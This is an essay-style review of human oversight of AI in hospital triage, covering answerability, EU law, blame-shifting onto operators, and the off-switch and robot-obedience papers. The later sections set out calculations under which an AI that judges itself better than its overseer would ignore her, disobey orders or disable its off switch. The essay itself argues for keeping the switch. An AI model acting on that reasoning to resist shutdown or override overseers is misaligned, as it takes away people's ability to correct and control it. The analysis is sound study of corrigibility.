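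Baum and colleagues develop a moral version of the argument, which they call strict moral answerability. Whoever is in charge of an AI agent owes an account of her reasons to the people it harms, even if she did nothing wrong. Suppose a woman's daughter asks why her mother waited three hours with a heart attack. The medical director can reply in several ways:

- She can justify what happened, by showing that the rules she set were right and the system followed them.
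- She can offer an excuse, by admitting that the rules were inadequate but showing that she could not reasonably have known.
- She can show that preventing this kind of harm was not part of her role, or that the system did not cause it.
- If none of these is true, she can admit the failure and apologise.

Owing an answer is different from deserving blame. The director becomes open to blame only if she can neither justify nor excuse what happened.

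The word "strict" comes from law, where some offences require no intention, recklessness or negligence. The philosopher David Shoemaker objects that people can answer only for harms they had an opportunity to avoid. If nobody could have foreseen that the system would misread this patient's symptoms, the director had no such opportunity. Baum and colleagues adopt their co-author Maximilian Kiener's reply that the director had an earlier opportunity to take precautions against this type of harm, which is enough for her to owe an account.

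This still works fairly well when the human is less able than the system, because the director doesn't need to be able to judge individual marks. She can say how the hospital tested the system, why it preferred the system to its own doctors, and what it will now change. That answers the daughter, though perhaps not in the way she wanted. But if nobody can reconstruct why the system marked the daughter's mother not urgent, the director can't explain that decision, only the hospital's policy.

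Baum and colleagues insist that the daughter still has a claim to an answer in that case. This seems right, but the claim is worth less to her if nobody can give the explanation. The competence gap can also weaken Kiener's reply, because a director who cannot tell useful precautions from useless ones had less of an opportunity than Kiener assumes.

### Does a hospital owe patients a human decision?

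Corrêa and colleagues illustrate empathy with the example of a teacher whose student keeps failing assignments. The teacher talks to the student, learns that he is looking after his siblings, and extends his deadlines. A system that applied the same standard to everyone would penalise him.

Part of the teacher's advantage is information that the student could also give to a machine. A system that asked about his home life might treat him just as fairly. If so, this defence depends on current systems not asking, and would weaken as they improved.

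A stronger version of the argument is that people deserve to have someone who understands fear and pain consider their case, whether or not this changes the result. A competence gap doesn't refute that, but giving the final decision to a 95% accurate doctor instead of a 99% accurate system means four more errors per hundred patients. Some patients might accept that risk for themselves, but in a shared queue they would also impose it on others. The hospital could instead let the system set the order and have a nurse listen to each patient, explain the decision and pass on any objection, none of which requires her to judge cases better than the system does.

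EU data protection law already gives people a right to human intervention in some fully automated decisions. According to Corrêa and colleagues, official guidance says the person who intervenes must have "the authority and competence to change the decision". Otherwise the intervention is a token gesture. As with Article 26 of the AI Act, perhaps nobody in the hospital meets this requirement if competence means being able to improve on the system's decision.

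In its judgment on air passenger data, the EU's Court of Justice required member states to give the officials who review automated matches "clear and precise rules". Similar rules could help a less able reviewer in a hospital. She might check whether the system had the right patient's record and an up-to-date blood pressure reading, which she can do reliably even if she can't judge the mark.

### Building in distrust

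*Institutionalised distrust and human oversight of artificial intelligence* (Laux, 2023) starts from evidence that overseers may be incompetent or have harmful incentives. Laux wants institutions to design the role on the assumption that overseers may fail. The idea comes from democratic theory, in which people have better reason to trust a government when its institutions take into account the possibility that it is untrustworthy. One of his six principles is justification, which underlies his proposal for detailed reports on automated systems.

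Outside review works better against bad motives than against a lack of ability. If managers want fewer patients marked urgent, a reviewer from outside the hospital can notice that nurses rarely move anyone up the queue. But however reviewers are organized, they can't catch errors that none of them knows enough to recognize.

The same distrust can reasonably extend to the provider, which profits when hospitals believe its system is accurate. An outsider who is worse at triage than the system can still demand test results and stop the hospital from using the system if none arrive. Voters do something similar when they remove a government whose budget they could not have written. This distrust justifies a human check on the organisations behind a system, but not letting a nurse override every mark.

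### Blame without control

Giving someone responsibility can also make things worse for them. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) analysed several well-known accidents involving automated systems and introduced the term in the title. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. According to a summary of her work by EPIC, an organisation for ethnographers, a moral crumple zone instead protects the technology at the expense of the nearest human operator, who takes the blame when the whole system fails.

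Slate's *Why do blame humans when automation fails?* (2016) uses airline pilots as an example. Software controls a modern aircraft for most of a flight, but US regulations make the pilots legally responsible throughout, and courts have consistently upheld this.

A competence gap would put the triage nurse in an even worse position. Her manager can ask why she didn't catch a wrong mark, or why she overrode a correct one from a system that is right 99% of the time. She can't tell which mistake she is about to make, but either choice may look careless after a patient has been harmed.

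Wilson and colleagues criticise the organisations that benefit from such arrangements. They call it "humanwashing", by analogy with greenwashing, when talk of a "human in the loop" makes a system look safe without saying what the human does. One of their examples is a 2023 UK government white paper, which contrasts chatbots that need little oversight with a triage system that makes recommendations to a person. The contrast is meant to reassure readers, but they can't tell from it whether the person can recognise a bad recommendation.

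Some legal rules have rewarded this vagueness. Wilson and colleagues point out that the EU's proposed AI Liability Directive, since withdrawn, excluded systems in which a human played a role. This gave companies a reason to say that a person was involved. Certain data protection rights likewise apply only to fully automated decisions, although the *SCHUFA* judgment makes it harder for companies to avoid these rights by adding someone who merely approves the result.

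### How defenders of oversight reply

Baum and colleagues would first distinguish owing an answer from taking the blame. A nurse who owes an answer can give a justification, such as having followed a reasonable procedure, or an excuse, such as having had no way to know that the mark was wrong. If the person in charge set sensible rules and the system failed to follow them, the provider must answer for the failure. More than one party can owe a full answer for the same harm, so neither the provider's answer nor the hospital's cancels the other.

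They think organisations should hold back systems that people cannot genuinely oversee, so in their view a hospital that puts a nurse in charge of such a system has done something wrong before any patient is harmed.

These replies are good in theory, but an angry family, a newspaper or an employer looking for someone to dismiss may treat an answer as an admission of fault. The theory also doesn't settle who should pay compensation, which is often what matters most to the people involved.

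Corrêa and colleagues call the people assigned to oversee a system "the last and weakest link in the oversight chain" and worry that these overseers will bear too much of the burden, since Article 14 contains little about how organisations should support them. As a more practical remedy, they think the deployer should define and test the overseer's tasks, and take responsibility for them, because only the deployer decides the overseer's role.

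This suggests that responsibility should match control. The nurse could be responsible for examining the patient and following the procedure. The hospital could be responsible for choosing the system and for how many marks each nurse must review, and the provider for the system's accuracy and instructions. The nurse would not be responsible for missing an error that no nurse could have spotted. An organisation that won't accept this division probably wants her there to take the blame.

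### The off-switch game

Even if people have good reasons to keep authority over a system, the system may calculate that they are about to use that authority badly. Researchers have studied whether a system designed to serve people would then let them switch it off.

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, model this with one robot and one human. The robot's goal is to do what is best for the human, but it isn't sure what that is. It is considering an action and has three options:

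1. It can act at once, which bypasses the human.
2. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
3. It can announce the action and wait. The human then either allows it or switches the robot off.

If the human always judges correctly, waiting is never worse than the other two options, because she allows the action when it is good for her and prevents it when it is bad. If the robot is unsure whether the action is good or bad, waiting is strictly better, because her choice gives it information it lacks. The robot needs no instinct to obey, since her pressing the switch is evidence that the action would have been a mistake.

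The result changes if the switch carries no information. If lightning could turn the robot off at random, the robot would never gain by waiting for a strike instead of taking the better of its other two options, acting and switching itself off. The same is true of waiting for a human who presses the switch more or less at random.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. It would be irresponsible for the car to offer the toddler an off switch, because the car's task is clear and the child could neither recognise a fault nor respond sensibly to one. Someone who expects AI systems to become vastly more capable than people could say that we will all be in the toddler's position.

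### When does deferring pay?

An invented example shows when asking a human helps. Suppose a triage agent is considering whether to move a patient up the queue. The move is right with probability *p*, and it is worth +10 if right and −10 if wrong. The agent can ask a nurse whether the move is right, and the nurse answers incorrectly with probability *e*.

Acting without asking is worth 10*p* − 10(1 − *p*), or 20*p* − 10. If the agent defers, it gains 10 when the move is good and the nurse allows it, and loses 10 when the move is bad and she allows it anyway. Deferring is therefore worth:

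10*p*(1 − *e*) − 10(1 − *p*)*e* = 10*p* − 10*e*

With *p* = 0.6, acting is worth 2 and deferring is worth 6 − 10*e*, so deferring is better if the nurse errs less than 40% of the time. With *p* = 0.95, acting is worth 9 and deferring is worth 9.5 − 10*e*, so she must err less than 5% of the time. Whenever the agent would otherwise act, deferring is better only if *e* is below 1 − *p*, so the nurse must be wrong less often than the agent. This is the same break-even condition as for overrides, but the system calculates it instead of the hospital.

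On this calculation, a system that is better than its overseer should ignore her. Designers could try to prevent this by making the system more uncertain, but *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes this as a fine balance, because a system that is too uncertain keeps asking and becomes too inefficient to be useful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that the loss from added uncertainty grows more quickly when the system has more actions to choose from.

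The game also covers only one decision, and the human's choice is the robot's only source of information about what she wants. If the robot had another source, it might have a reason to disable the switch, consult that source and then decide for itself.

### What obedience costs

In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) studied a robot that receives a series of orders. It can follow each one literally, or use all the orders so far to estimate what the human wants and act on that estimate. They proved that the best possible robot obeys every order only if the human never makes mistakes. If the human does make mistakes, a robot that always obeys is limited by the human's ability, while one that learns from the orders can do better.

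If the human errs more often, the robot gains more from disobeying, but it also learns her preferences more slowly because her orders are less informative. As its estimate improves, it gradually loses the uncertainty that made it defer, and it disobeys more until it follows only the orders it would have chosen anyway.

This assumes that the robot has a correct model of what people could want. Milli and colleagues also ran simulations with incorrect models. When the model left out something the human cared about, the robot obeyed less often than it should have and sometimes did worse than a robot that always obeyed. When the model included irrelevant considerations, the robot obeyed more often than necessary but still did better than one that always obeyed.

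Suppose a triage agent's model includes how sick patients are and how long they have waited, but not whether they feel safe. A nurse suspects that the man who came in with a frightened woman is violent, so she orders the agent to move the woman ahead of him. Nothing in its model could justify this order, so the agent treats it as a mistake. Each such order lowers the agent's estimate of the nurse's reliability, although the fault is in its model.

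Milli and colleagues suggest a way to detect when a robot's model is missing something. The robot obeys its first few orders regardless, and checks how often its own estimate would have led it to do the same. If it would often have refused, its model is probably missing something, and it should keep obeying. In their simulations, a trial period of ten orders improved results when the model was missing something and did no harm otherwise. They conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but that designers should err on the side of obedience until then.

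### Why people should keep the switch anyway

In the triage calculation, *p* is the agent's own estimate, which may be wrong. Suppose the agent puts *p* at 0.95 when the true figure is 0.6, and the nurse errs 20% of the time. The agent calculates that acting is worth 9 and deferring 7.5, so it acts. In reality, acting is worth 2 and deferring 4. Repeating the calculation wouldn't expose the mistake, since the agent would use the same wrong estimate.

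Ordinary overconfidence is not enough to justify deferring every time. Asking the nurse loses 1.5 per decision if the agent's estimate is right and gains 2 if the agent is overconfident. People would have to think the agent at least 43% likely to be overconfident before they could expect asking to help on average.

An agent with wrong values can do far more damage than one that misjudges a place in the queue. Suppose there is a 1% chance that the agent's values are wrong in a way that gives its action a value of −1,000, and that its estimate of 0.95 is otherwise correct. Acting without asking is then worth about −1.1 on average. Asking a person who errs 20% of the time is worth about 5.4, because she prevents four disasters in five. Her veto is well worth having even though she makes far more mistakes than the agent in ordinary cases.

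People can't rely on the agent to do this second calculation. If its values are wrong, it may confidently count the disaster as a success. From outside, an agent that resists being stopped because it is right may look exactly like one that resists because its values are wrong. People therefore have a reason to want a system that accepts being stopped even when it calculates that it should carry on.

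However, the person must be able to recognise at least some disasters. If she could only guess, asking her would be worth about −0.5, and it would be better not to use the agent at all. She needs some independent sign that something is wrong, such as a sudden rise in deaths in the waiting room, but she doesn't need to match the agent's skill at triage.

A system with an off switch also doesn't have to ask permission for every decision. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) describes the aim as a system that people can safely turn off, that neither blocks nor forces its own shutdown, and that otherwise does its job well. A medical director could let such a system run for months without interrupting it, and keeping the switch would do her patients very little harm in that time. If she pressed it by mistake, the harm would come from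 the extra errors her staff made until she turned the system back on.
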